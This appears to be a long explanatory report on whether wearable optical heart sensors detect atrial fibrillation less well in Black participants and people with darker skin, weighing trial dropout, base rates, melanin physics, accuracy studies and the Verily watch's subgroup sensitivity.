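In *Racial and Ethnic Representation and Study Engagement in a Siteless Digital Clinical Trial*, Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2025) analyzed the 2,044 Apple trial participants who received an alert and identified as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They compared the groups' odds of completing the first visit (the share who completed it divided by the share who did not), adjusting for demographic characteristics and other illnesses.

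| Group | Odds of completing the first visit, relative to white participants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Hispanic | 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.66 |

Among the fewer than a thousand people who completed the visit, Nguyen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in who returned the patch. With so few people, they could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the clearest losses came before participants had spoken to a doctor.

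A rough calculation shows how much of the Fitbit gap such dropout could explain. If white participants completed the first visit at the trial-wide rate of 35.3 percent, their odds of completing it were 0.353/0.647, or 0.546. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.61 gives odds of 0.333 for Black participants, or a completion rate of 25.0 percent. Black participants would then have been 71 percent as likely as white participants to complete the visit. If nothing else differed, their yield would have been 71 percent of 7.7 percent, or 5.4 percent.

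Dropout would then account for about 2.2 of the 5.5 percentage points between the two groups, or about 40 percent of the gap. This estimate is very uncertain because the odds ratio has a wide confidence interval. Dropout would explain about 70 percent of the gap with an odds ratio of 0.39, and about 6 percent with an odds ratio of 0.94.

The calculation also uses a number from one trial to explain results in another. The Apple trial began two and a half years earlier and recruited owners of a different device. Fitbit's participants could earn up to $50 for each video visit, which may have kept more of them in the trial. The odds ratio is also adjusted, so it excludes any dropout related to differences in age or health, whereas the raw yield includes it.

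A yield of 5.4 percent would mean about ten confirmed cases among 180 people. If ten were expected, four or fewer would occur by chance only about 3 percent of the time, so dropout of this size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But at the low end of the confidence interval, the expected number would be about seven, and four would not be unusual.

The same arithmetic applies to other groups, such as Asian participants in the Apple trial, whose odds ratio of 0.40 would roughly halve the yield of a detector that worked equally well on everyone.

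### Less recorded AF, despite more risk factors

Black Americans are less likely than white Americans to have a diagnosis of AF. The review *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Tamirisa, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2021) reports that in US hospital discharge records, 11.3 percent of white patients had AF, compared with 4.6 percent of Black patients. The difference appeared in every age group above 50, so white patients being older does not fully explain it. It also cites two large studies of California hospitals, in which the odds of having AF were about 0.5 times those of white patients for Black patients, 0.6 times for Hispanic patients and 0.7 times for Asian patients.

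The gap is narrower in insurance claims, where Hulstaert, Boehme and colleagues found AF in 4.9 percent of Black adults and 5.9 percent of white adults between 2017 and 2020 (*Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups*, 2024).

High blood pressure, diabetes and obesity all raise the risk of AF, and all are more common among Black Americans. This was also true in REGARDS, a study that followed nearly 14,000 people for 9.4 years, but its Black participants had less than half the risk of developing AF that white participants had (relative risk 0.46). Researchers call this the AF paradox. Tamirisa and colleagues describe a similar pattern among South Asians in the United Kingdom, who have more diabetes and high blood pressure than white people but much less recorded AF.

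Biology may partly explain why few Black participants with alerts had AF confirmed. The left atrium tends to be larger in white people than in East Asian, South Asian and some Black populations, and a larger atrium is more prone to AF. In two American cohorts, each additional 10 percent of European ancestry was associated with a 13 percent higher risk of AF. Geneticists have not found variants that account for the whole difference. Fitbit (2025) lists European ancestry as a risk factor for AF in the instructions for its alerts.

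The other possibility is that doctors miss more AF in Black people. Intermittent AF is more likely to go unrecorded in a person who has fewer appointments. Prineas, Soliman and colleagues (2009), in *The Sensitivity of the Method Used to Detect Atrial Fibrillation*, proposed that earlier studies' methods had distorted the comparison between Black and white Americans in this way. In one US study that Tamirisa and colleagues cite, Black people whose ECG showed AF were about a third as likely as white people to know they had it. Missed AF could have serious consequences, because in another cohort Black people with AF were 1.5 to 2 times as likely as white people with AF to have a stroke, develop heart failure or die.

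Cost and insurance cannot be the only obstacles. *Ethnic Differences in Atrial Fibrillation in the United Kingdom* followed volunteers for 11 years in a country with universal health care. Black, South Asian and Chinese participants had less AF recorded than white participants, even after adjustment for weight, blood pressure, diabetes and other illnesses. But some groups may see a doctor less often even when care is free, so some under-diagnosis could remain.

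### Does long ECG monitoring close the gap?

Researchers can test for under-diagnosis by giving everyone the same ECG monitor. Heckbert and Austin (2020), in *Differences by Race/Ethnicity*, did this with 1,556 members of the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), an American cohort that had enrolled people without known heart disease. Their average age was 74 at the time of monitoring. The researchers looked up who had been diagnosed with AF over the previous 14.4 years, then had all the participants wear a monitor for 14 days.

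| | White | Black | Hispanic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF diagnosed over 14.4 years | 11.3% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 9.9% |
| AF on the 14-day monitor | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Black participants were diagnosed with AF less often than white participants, but the monitor detected it at nearly the same rate in both groups. Heckbert and Austin take this as support for the view that doctors recognize AF less often in Black people.

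The result is imprecise because only about 390 participants were Black, and about 25 of them had AF on the monitor. The true rate among Black participants could be anywhere from 45 percent lower to 45 percent higher than the white rate. The participants had also survived and stayed well enough to attend an examination about 16 years after they enrolled.

Most other monitoring studies still show a gap. Tamirisa et al. compare MESA with four of them, by Lau et al. (2013), Kamel et al. (2016), Rooney et al. (2019) and Chen et al. (2019).

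| Study | People studied | AF in white participants | AF in Black participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooney | 2,616 older adults who wore an ECG patch for up to two weeks | 3.3% of men, 2.5% of women | 2.1% of men, 1.6% of women |
| Lau | 2,580 patients with implanted heart devices, followed for 2.5 years | 18.0% | 8 to 10% in Black, Chinese and Japanese patients |
| Chen | 47,417 Medicare patients with implanted heart devices | 17.6 new cases per 100 people per year (all non-Black patients) | 12.2 new cases per 100 people per year |
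| Kamel | 101,773 patients with a new pacemaker, followed for 3.7 years | 25.5% | 21.4% |

Each of these studies has a weakness. Only about a dozen Black participants in Rooney's study had AF, and Lau's included 73 Black patients. Chen's and Kamel's studies had far more patients but took their diagnoses from billing records. A doctor still had to notice the AF that the device had picked up and enter it in a claim, so the results do not rule out under-diagnosis. After adjustment, Black patients in Kamel's study had a rate of AF only 9 percent lower than white patients, and a rate of atrial flutter 29 percent higher. Flutter is a closely related rhythm, and the Fitbit trial counted it together with AF.

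Better evidence comes from patients who received an implanted monitor to look for AF after a stroke with no identifiable cause. In *Racial Differences in the Incidence of Atrial Fibrillation After Cryptogenic Stroke*, Laslett, Haddad and colleagues (2021) found that the rate of new AF was about half as high in Black patients as in white patients (hazard ratio 0.49, confidence interval 0.26 to 0.82). The rate in Hispanic patients was 39 percent of the rate in white patients. Implanted monitors record for months or years, so detecting AF did not depend on a well-timed ECG.

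Hulstaert and colleagues used insurance claims to examine whether under-diagnosis explains the gap in AF rates between Black and white patients. They assumed that doctors check nearly everyone for AF after a stroke caused by a blocked artery, so a gap due to under-diagnosis should shrink in such patients. In 2019, however, the rate of new AF was 10 percent lower in Black adults than in white adults overall, and the gap was wider, at 18 percent, among those with a recent stroke. These rates were not adjusted for age, and the data supplier had inferred each patient's race from name and location.

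AF is probably less common in Black Americans, though the difference may well be smaller than medical records suggest. MESA is the main evidence against a difference, but its margin of error is wide enough to include a substantial one.

### How the base rate affects the Fitbit yield

Of the two explanations of the paradox, only the one in which AF is really less common in Black people could account for a lower yield among Black participants. If doctors instead miss more AF in Black people, more undiagnosed AF remains for the device to find, and the yield should be higher.

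Suppose the difference is as large as Laslett and colleagues found, so that Black participants had half the odds of undiagnosed AF. If the detector works equally well in both groups, the odds that an alert is true would also halve, reducing the share of patches showing AF from 32.2 to 19.2 percent.

The real reduction would be smaller. The patch missed some intermittent AF, so more than 32.2 percent of alerts were actually correct, and halving the odds reduces a high share less. For example, it would reduce a 90 percent share only to 82 percent. The last calculated row of the next table is therefore a lower limit under these assumptions.

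| Assumption about Black participants | Yield | Confirmed cases among 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No difference from white participants | 7.7% | 14 |
| Odds of completing the first visit 0.61 times as high | 5.4% | 10 |
| The same dropout, and odds of AF half as high | 3.2% | 6 |
| Actual result | 2.2% | 4 |

If about six cases were expected, finding four would be well within chance. Dropout and a lower base rate of AF could therefore explain nearly the whole gap, even if the device was equally accurate on everyone. But this requires a large real difference in AF rates between the groups. If undiagnosed AF was equally common in both, as the MESA monitors might suggest, the expected number stays at ten and another factor probably contributed to the gap.

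### False alerts and missed episodes

A detector that is less accurate in Black participants could explain the rest of the difference. More false alerts would reduce the share of patches that show AF. Lower sensitivity would also reduce it, because the device would raise fewer true alerts but just as many false ones.

The example detector from the previous section shows why these causes are hard to tell apart. It has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. The table gives its results for 100,000 people with a base rate of 1.4 percent, then the results when one thing is changed at a time.

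| Change | True alerts | False alerts | All alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,330 | 986 | 2,316 | 57% |
| Base rate halved | 665 | 993 | 1,658 | 40% |
| Sensitivity halved | 665 | 986 | 1,651 | 40% |
| False-alarm rate doubled | 1,330 | 1,972 | 3,302 | 40% |

All three changes reduce the PPV to 40 percent. The number of true alerts is proportional to both the sensitivity and the base rate, so halving either has almost the same effect on PPV as doubling the false-alarm rate. Patch results from alerted people would therefore look the same in each case, even if everyone returned a patch.

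The total number of alerts helps somewhat to separate the possible explanations, because only extra false alarms would increase it. White people made up 73 percent of the Fitbit trial's participants but 81 percent of those alerted, so the alert rate was about 1.1 percent for white participants and 0.7 percent for everyone else. A large excess of false alarms among the other participants would have raised their rate, so these figures are some evidence against one.

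The evidence is weak, though. Alerts were five times as common in people aged 65 and over, so the lower rate could mean that the other participants were younger. Black participants also received only about a fifth of the alerts in this mixed group, so their rate could have been quite different from the group's. A lower base rate and lower sensitivity would both reduce the number of alerts, so the comparison cannot separate the two.

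Lubitz and colleagues broke down the trial's PPV by sex, age and stroke risk, but not by race, an omission that *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* criticizes. A breakdown by race would have shown very little about whether the alerts were less accurate in Black participants. In the whole trial, about two-thirds of the people with AF on the patch had another alert while wearing it. At that rate, the four Black participants with AF would have contributed about three correct alerts.

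The number of Black participants who returned a patch would at least separate dropout from the other causes. Separating the base rate from sensitivity would also require ECGs from people who received no alert, but the Fitbit trial sent patches only to people who had received one. The counts are by race rather than skin tone, so they cannot show whether the effect of skin tone on the optical sensor played a part.

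## Skin tone: what melanin does to the optical pulse signal

Studies using simulations, artificial fingers and volunteers show that melanin weakens the optical sensor's green light signal, sometimes severely. Most wearables still measure average heart rate at rest about as accurately on dark skin as on light skin. The weaker signal mainly causes missing readings, occasional very large errors and errors during hard exercise.

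### Two trips through the epidermis

Melanin lies in the epidermis, the thin outer layer of the skin, which contains no blood. The vessels that produce the pulse signal lie underneath, so light from a wrist sensor crosses the epidermis on its way in and on its way out.

Melanin absorbs short wavelengths most. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light-tissue interactions* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2024) uses a formula in which melanin's absorption is proportional to the wavelength to the power of −3.33. By that formula, melanin absorbs green light (530 nanometers) about twice as strongly as red (660) and nearly seven times as strongly as infrared (940). Watchmakers still prefer green because blood also absorbs it strongly, which makes the pulse stand out. Green light also gives more accurate heart rates than red during movement, according to *The Importance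 of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*.

The Beer-Lambert law gives the share of light that passes straight through an absorbing layer:

T = e^(−μd)

Here μ is how strongly the layer absorbs and d is its thickness. After two crossings, the remaining share is T². Suppose that without melanin the tissue would return a steady amount of light D, and that each pulse would change it by A. Melanin multiplies both by T², which cancels:

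AC/DC = (T² × A) / (T² × D) = A / D

A layer that only absorbs light therefore dims the steady and pulsing parts of the signal equally and leaves the AC/DC ratio unchanged. The pulse still becomes harder to detect, because some noise does not dim with the light. The table uses the earlier example of a sensor that reads 1,000 units and a pulse that moves the reading by 10. It assumes green light, an epidermis 0.063 millimeters thick, the melanin contents that Al-Halawani and colleagues chose for light and dark skin, and an invented electronic noise of 1 unit.

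| | Light left after two crossings | Steady part | Pulsing part | AC/DC ratio | Pulse divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No melanin | 100% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Light skin | 84% | 836 | 8.4 | 1% | 8.4 |
| Dark skin | 12% | 117 | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2 |

In the last row, the pulse is barely larger than the noise. The sensor's limited resolution also makes the peak of the pulse wave hard to locate. If the sensor records light in steps of one unit, the whole wave spans about one step.

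When a watch shifts on the wrist, the light reaching the sensor changes roughly in proportion to its brightness. Melanin therefore dims this distortion along with the pulse signal, so on this simple account it should not make movement much more harmful.

The law does not account for the scattering of light in real skin. Some light returns from the surface or shallow layers without reaching any pulsing blood, so it adds only to the steady part of the signal. As melanin dims the light from deeper layers, this shallow light makes up more of the total and the AC/DC ratio falls. Calculating how far it falls requires a simulation.

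### What the simulations add

A Monte Carlo simulation sends millions of virtual photons into a model of the skin. Each photon takes random steps, and at each step chance determines whether the tissue absorbs or deflects it. The researchers count the photons that reach the detector, then run the model again with more blood in the vessels. The difference between the two counts is the pulsing part of the signal.

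*Monte Carlo analysis of optical heart rate sensors in commercial wearables* (Ajmal, Boonya-Ananta and colleagues, 2021) modeled three watches on people with skin types I to VI and a body mass index (BMI) from 20 to 45. *Synthetic photoplethysmography (PPG) of the radial artery through parallelized Monte Carlo* (Boonya-Ananta and colleagues) modeled a clinical sensor that uses red and infrared light. A later review, *What do we know about the epidermis' optical properties*, repeated the Apple Watch simulation and changed only the melanin.

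| Simulation | What changed | Loss of signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ajmal and colleagues | Light to dark skin, without obesity | 6.6% |
| Ajmal and colleagues | Skin tone and BMI together | Up to 61.2% (Fitbit Versa 2), 32.9% (Polar M600), 32% (Apple Watch 5) |
| *Synthetic photoplethysmography* | Light to dark skin, without obesity | 4.66% |
| *What do we know about the epidermis' optical properties* | Light to dark skin, Apple Watch 5 | 32.65% |
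| Al-Halawani and colleagues | Light to dark skin, fingertip | About 86% in red light, 12% in infrared |

The first two rows suggest that obesity matters more than skin tone. But in the newer Apple Watch simulation, melanin alone caused as much loss as melanin and obesity combined did in the older one.

The results disagree partly because nobody knows exactly how much light dark skin absorbs. Modelers represent skin tone as the percentage of the epidermis made up of melanin-containing particles, and they have used values from 1 to 43 percent. The review found no standard way to match these percentages to the Fitzpatrick scale or any other skin tone scale. It found only five experimental studies of the epidermis's optical properties, and only one, from 1981, included Black skin. Even for white skin, the published absorption values at 800 nanometers differed by a factor of 100.

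The large red-light loss in the fingertip simulation is especially doubtful because, as Al-Halawani and colleagues point out, melanin should in principle cancel out of the AC/DC ratio. Their photon counts are more convincing evidence that melanin simply dims the light. Of ten million red photons sent through the simulated finger, 1,791 reached the detector with light skin and 55 with dark skin. In infrared light, the counts were 9,655 and 4,408.

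### An artificial finger

Physical models avoid some of these uncertainties because a real sensor takes the measurements. Osorio-Sanchez, May and Kyriacou (2026, *Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography using vascular finger phantoms*) cast a silicone finger with a network of small channels and pumped dark fluid through it 60 times a minute. They covered it with a pale, medium or dark silicone skin and kept the current to the lamps constant. The table shows the results for reflected light. Signal-to-noise ratio is in decibels (dB), and a drop of 10 dB means a tenfold fall in signal power relative to noise.

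| | Pale | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: height of pulse (volts) | 2.01 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Green: AC/DC ratio | 6.2% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Green: signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | 28.7 | 22.1 | 15.4 |
| Infrared: height of pulse (volts) | 8.57 | 7.71 | 5.59 |
| Infrared: AC/DC ratio | 5.9% | 4.9% | 4.3% |
| Infrared: signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | 38.1 | 39.1 | 38.3 |

With the dark skin, the green pulse lost 84 percent of its height, but the AC/DC ratio fell by only 43 percent, so the steady light (DC) fell by about 71 percent. Most of the loss was therefore the dimming that the Beer-Lambert law describes, and scattering added to it. The infrared pulse also shrank, but its signal-to-noise ratio did not fall.

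The green loss may not be the same size in human skin. Based on the silicone's measured absorption, two straight passes through the dark silicone skin should have removed only about 6 percent more light than two through the pale one. The observed loss was larger, so either the light traveled a long way sideways through the silicone or the finished layers absorbed more than the test samples did. The experiment also did not include movement or automatic brightness control.

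### How accurate heart rates are on dark skin

Studies of volunteers test the complete device, including any compensation for a weak signal. Koerber and colleagues reviewed ten such studies with 469 participants, and DAIC's *How Accurate is Smartwatch Heart Data* (2022) covers the presentation of their results. Four of the studies found lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results, according to *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025).

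Hung and colleagues then tested a Fitbit during cycling. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study to find no overall effect of skin tone, tested six devices at rest, while walking and while typing. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* (Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested a Garmin watch on people walking or jogging outdoors. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* (Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) measured skin color with an instrument and tested three devices during cycling. *Prospective validation of smartphone-based heart rate and respiratory rate measurement algorithms* (Bae, Borac and colleagues at Google, 2022) tested a phone camera that reads the pulse from a fingertip.

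| Study | People | Darkest group | Average error in heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent and colleagues | 53 | 19 (types V and VI) | No significant difference; at rest, 8.6 beats per minute in type V and 10.6 in type VI |
| Bae and colleagues | 95 | 32 (type VI) | 1.8% in both the lightest and the darkest group |
| Icenhower and colleagues | 29 | 7 (types V and VI) | No significant difference |
| Hung and colleagues | 25 | 9 (types V and VI) | At rest, 2.3 beats per minute in light skin and 3.0 in dark; in hard exercise, 3.5 and 16.5 |
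| Mulholland and colleagues | 28 | 10 (dark by instrument) | No effect of skin tone on Apple or Garmin watch; about 1 beat per minute on a SlateSafety armband |

The studies that found no difference were too small to rule one out. Bent and colleagues calculated that they needed 48 participants, but their article says they accepted a false-positive risk of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.05. If this is not a misprint, the study was much weaker than it appears. At 0.05, a simple comparison of six groups with the same assumed effect would need about 150 people. The devices' readings also lagged behind the ECG by up to 43 seconds, which added error for all participants, but correcting for the lag did not change the conclusions.

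*Response To: Investigating sources of inaccuracy* (Colvonen, 2021) contrasted the result with earlier studies that found larger errors on darker skin, and criticized the sample size and the use of the Fitzpatrick scale. *Reply* (Bent, Enache and colleagues, 2021) defended the sample size but agreed that visual scales are imperfect. Newer hardware may explain part of the disagreement, since an earlier study that linked darker skin to larger errors used watches from 2014 to 2016.

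The strongest positive result, from Hung and colleagues, also has weaknesses. All eight people with light skin were women, while the group with dark skin was mostly men and had a higher average BMI. The error of 16.5 beats per minute comes from 26 readings in nine people, and the readings varied so widely that a few very bad ones could account for much of the error.

Occasional large errors appear in other studies too. Icenhower and colleagues found extreme errors in two participants, both among the seven with the darkest skin. By chance, both would fall in that group about one time in 20. In the study by Mulholland and colleagues, people with dark skin made up 36 percent of the participants but 56 to 62 percent of the outliers, depending on the device. The researchers removed those outliers before testing whether skin tone affected accuracy, so their finding of little or no effect applies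 only to the remaining readings.

Missing data followed a similar pattern. Excluding recording failures, dark-skinned participants accounted for 85 percent of the missing data from the SlateSafety armband, 50 percent from the Apple Watch and 33 percent from the Garmin. Only about 2 percent of the Apple Watch's data went missing without a known cause, so its 50 percent is a share of a small amount. Bent and colleagues found no significant difference in missing data between skin tones.

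A meta-analysis by Singh, Bennett and colleagues (2024), *Impact of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximetry Blood Oxygenation*, found that heart-rate errors were more scattered on dark skin, but it adds little independent evidence. Average bias was close to zero in every group, while 95 percent of errors fell between about −34 and +33 beats per minute on dark skin, compared with −16 and +14 on light skin. Of the four heart-rate studies in the analysis, only the one by Bent and colleagues included people with skin types V and VI. The figures for light skin also drew on other studies with other devices, so the wider scatter on dark skin could come from the devices that Bent and colleagues tested.

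AF alerts rely on readings taken at rest, and the resting results for average heart rate are reassuring. The missing data are more worrying because they mean less monitoring.

### Why a correct heart rate is not enough

Errors in timing individual beats have little effect on average heart rate. Suppose a heart beats exactly every 800 milliseconds, and noise makes the software mark one peak 100 milliseconds late. The interval before that peak becomes 900 milliseconds and the one after it 700, so the two still average 800.

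| | Intervals (ms) | Average (ms) | RMSSD (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rhythm | 800, 800, 800, 800, 800, 800 | 800 | 0 |
| One peak marked late | 800, 800, 900, 700, 800, 800 | 800 | 110 |

The heart rate is still exactly 75 beats a minute, but RMSSD, the measure of irregularity described earlier, has risen from 0 to 110. Enough errors of this kind could make a regular pulse look like AF. Noise can also hide true AF. After a very short interval, the heart has had little time to fill and pumps less blood, so the pulse is weak and easy to miss.

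Some methods measure heart rate without locating individual beats. The phone app that Bae and colleagues tested finds the dominant frequency in a 30-second recording. A few blurred peaks hardly change that frequency, so the app's equal accuracy across skin tones is weak evidence about beat timing. Smoothing also reduced the heart-rate error of most devices in the study by Bent and colleagues, but averaging over many beats would remove the irregularity that an AF detector needs.

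Bent and colleagues examined beat-to-beat variation, including RMSSD, and found no difference in accuracy between skin tones. They could do this for only one of the six devices, the Empatica E4 research wristband, and only at rest. The wristband's software had already removed beats it classified as unreliable.

In *Biostrap Kairos Wristband Versus Electrocardiography for Resting Heart Rate Variability Assessment*, Flatt, Blalock and colleagues (2025) tested the wristband on 40 healthy young adults and measured the melanin in the skin under it. The band's resting heart rate readings agreed with the ECG to within 1.5 beats per minute, but several of its measures of beat-to-beat variation agreed poorly. It increasingly underestimated one such measure, RMSSD, as the true value rose, which is a concern for AF detection because AF produces high RMSSD values.

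Melanin was unrelated to the errors in all but one of these measures. But Flatt and colleagues had excluded 16 wristband recordings for poor signal quality and every ECG that contained a premature beat, so the comparison covers only clean recordings of regular heartbeats. Sollee, Cheema and colleagues (2025) tested AF detection itself with a phone app in *Fibricheck detection capabilities for atrial fibrillation (FDA–AF)*. The app's sensitivity was 79.6 percent in skin types V and VI.

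### Why pulse oximeters err differently

Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in the blood, are the best-known optical devices with errors related to skin tone. They use the same kind of pulse signal as a watch but extract different information from it. Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than blood poor in oxygen. An oximeter therefore compares the strength of the pulse at the two wavelengths:

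R = (AC/DC in red) / (AC/DC in infrared)

The device converts R to an oxygen saturation using a calibration curve from tests on volunteers. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.8 gives 90 percent.

Dimming alone does not change R, but melanin can distort R if it lowers the red ratio more than the infrared one. A newer simulation study, *Analysis of the Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Oxygen Saturation* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2025), found that darker skin reduced the red signal by 3 to 4 percent and the infrared signal by less than 0.2 percent. If R fell by 4 percent, from 0.8 to 0.77, the device would show an oxygen saturation of about 91 percent instead of 90. This error is small but systematic, and it makes patients seem healthier than they are.

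Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in 23 oximeter studies. On average, the devices overestimated saturation by 1.27 percentage points in people with dark skin and 0.70 points in those with light skin. Many of these studies recorded only race, which the meta-analysis converted to a pigmentation group.

These modest errors are also evidence against the 86 percent loss of red signal in the earlier fingertip simulation. A loss that large would reduce R from 0.8 to about 0.12, for which the approximation gives an impossible saturation of 107 percent.

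An oximeter can misread oxygen even when the pulse is strong and every beat is correctly timed. An AF detector depends on the timing of the pulse, so a slight shift in the balance between the two colors of light an oximeter compares should not affect it. *Agreement of consumer wearable pulse oximeters across activity conditions and skin pigmentation*, a study of 49 people, found no significant link between skin tone and oxygen error after correction for multiple tests, but this does not show that the watches time heartbeats equally well across skin tones.

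### Ways to measure skin tone

Errors in measuring skin tone can hide a real effect by grouping together people with different amounts of melanin. The Fitzpatrick scale is prone to this because it was designed to predict sunburn. Icenhower and colleagues assigned types with a ten-item questionnaire that covered eye color and how often people sunbathe, as well as skin color. Hung and colleagues had one researcher rate participants over a video call and another rate them in person. Mulholland and colleagues cite evidence that measured pigmentation varies widely within a single Fitzpatrick type, especially among the darker types.

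The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-shade Monk scale to represent darker skin better. A rater picks the shade closest to the person's skin. This removes the questions about sunburn, but the choice still depends on the rater's judgment and the lighting.

A colorimeter shines a standard light on the skin and measures the color that returns. Researchers convert the result to the individual typology angle (ITA):

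ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* measures lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* measures how yellow the skin is. Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 17 has an ITA of about 41 degrees, and skin with an L* of 35 and a b* of 14 has an ITA of about −47 degrees. Lower angles mean darker skin, and the angle closely tracks total melanin in the epidermis (R² = 0.96). Mulholland and colleagues classified skin below 10 degrees as dark. They report that a colorimeter can cost $20,000 or more.

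Where skin tone is measured also matters. Mulholland and colleagues found an average ITA of 31 degrees on the inner upper arm but 12 degrees where the devices sat. Bae and colleagues measured the cheek, although the phone read the pulse from a fingertip. The underside of the finger has much less melanin than the face, so even people with very dark cheeks may have had little pigment in the path of the light. Bae and colleagues' result may therefore not hold for a watch, which reads the pulse through the pigmented skin on the back of the wrist.

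### Brighter lamps and longer wavelengths

The simplest way to strengthen a weak signal is to make the lamp brighter. Garmin's and Apple's watches both do this, according to Icenhower and colleagues. In the worked example, the lamp would have to be about seven times as bright on dark skin as on light skin to return the same amount of light. A brighter lamp uses more power, and every lamp has a maximum brightness. In a statement quoted by Bent and colleagues, Garmin acknowledges that its sensor may use slightly more battery on darker skin.

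A brighter light source raises the pulse signal above the sensor's electronic noise and uses more of the sensor's range. It cannot restore the part of the AC/DC ratio lost to scattering, because it also increases the light that returns without reaching pulsing blood.

Melanin absorbs much less light at longer wavelengths. On the silicone finger, the infrared signal stood out from the noise equally well at all three skin tones. But movement disturbs red and infrared signals more than green ones, and blood absorbs much less red light than green, so red light gives a weaker pulse signal at the wrist. A device can combine colors, as the Kairos band does with two green lamps and one infrared, but this requires extra parts and processing.

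Designers can also move the detector farther from the light source, so that it receives more of its light from deeper tissue. In a simulation by Badolato, Little and Le (2024), increasing the distance from 0.5 to 3.3 millimeters raised the pulse signal by about 846 percent in people without obesity and 683 percent in people with severe obesity. But less light reaches a more distant detector, and melanin reduces the amount further. In the fingertip simulation by Al-Halawani and colleagues, very little red light reached a detector 5 millimeters or more away through moderate or dark skin.

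## The Verily Study Watch: lower sensitivity in Black participants

The Verily Study Watch, a prescription device, detected 97.2 percent of the AF that an ECG patch recorded in white participants but only 67.5 percent of the AF it recorded in Black participants. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Continuous, Real-Time Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (Poh, Battisti and colleagues, 2023) reported these figures, and Li and colleagues highlighted them in the same review as the Fitbit counts. They are more direct evidence than the Fitbit yield because participants wore the patch and the watch together, so the patch recorded the AF that the watch missed. However, the figure for Black participants is probably based on very few people.

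### How the study worked

Poh and colleagues enrolled 117 people with paroxysmal AF, which comes in episodes that stop on their own, at five American centers between September 2020 and May 2021. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry posted by Syfrah (2020), participants also had to meet at least one of four conditions: a planned procedure to treat AF, a recent recording showing AF at least a quarter of the time, a raised stroke risk score, or an enlarged left atrium. The last condition may have made it slightly easier for white people to qualify, since their left atria tend to be larger.

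Participants wore both the watch and the patch at home for up to 14 days. A convolutional network classified each 15-minute stretch of optical data as AF or not. Unlike the Fitbit and Apple alerts, it also worked while the wearer was moving. Verily trained the network on thousands of ECG recordings from the same brand of patch, then tuned it on optical recordings from similar watches, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reposts.

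The 111 people with usable data contributed 91,857 intervals of 15 minutes, an average of 828 each. Sensitivity was 96.1 percent (95% confidence interval 92.7 to 98.0) and specificity was 98.1 percent (97.2 to 99.1). The watch's estimates of AF burden, the share of time a person spends in AF, differed from the patch's by 0.8 percentage points on average.

These results cover only the intervals that the software could analyze. *A watch to monitor atrial fibrillation*, esanum's summary for doctors, reports that the software could not analyze an average of 23.7 percent of intervals, and that sensitivity was lower during vigorous activity.

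Nine of the paper's 16 authors worked for Verily or iRhythm, the maker of the patch. The lead investigator, cardiologist Hamid Ghanbari, is a paid consultant to Verily, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinical smart watch finds success at identifying atrial fibrillation*.

### How many people the subgroup figure could rest on

The watch missed about a third of AF intervals in Black participants but fewer than 3 in 100 in white participants. Li and colleagues don't report the number of Black participants or a confidence interval in their abstract. The FDA summary describes the participants by age, sex and region, but not by race or skin tone. Other published results still allow a rough estimate of how few Black participants there were.

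Although everyone in the study had a history of AF, most had no episodes during the two weeks. In a separate analysis of the same study, iRhythm found AF in 30.4 percent of participants, or about 34 people. Sensitivity could be calculated only from those people. If one participant in eight was Black, and Black participants were as likely as the others to have an episode, the 67.5 percent sensitivity for Black participants would be based on about four people.

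The overall sensitivity also suggests that Black participants contributed few of the AF intervals. If the watch detected 97.2 percent of AF intervals in everyone who was not Black, then Black participants supplied about 3.7 percent of all AF intervals, because 0.963 × 97.2 + 0.037 × 67.5 = 96.1. The 34 people in AF supplied an average of 2.9 percent each, so the Black subgroup could have been one person with a typical amount of AF, or several with very little.

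This estimate assumes that Poh and colleagues calculated the overall sensitivity by pooling all the intervals. If they used a statistical model that weighted people differently, the share could be higher or lower.

### Counting intervals and counting people

Interval-level sensitivity is the share of AF intervals that the watch flags. Person-level sensitivity is the share of people with AF whom it identifies. The two can differ greatly because someone who spends days in AF contributes hundreds of intervals, while someone with one short episode contributes one or two.

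The table shows an invented group of five people. In the first scenario, the watch gets a poor signal from person A, who has the most AF. In the second, it gets a poor signal from person E, who has the least.

| Person | AF intervals | Flagged if A's signal is poor | Flagged if E's signal is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 56 (31%) | 175 (97%) |
| B | 120 | 117 (98%) | 117 (98%) |
| C | 60 | 58 (97%) | 58 (97%) |
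| D | 30 | 29 (97%) | 29 (97%) |
| E | 10 | 10 (100%) | 3 (30%) |
| All | 400 | 270 (67.5%) | 382 (95.5%) |

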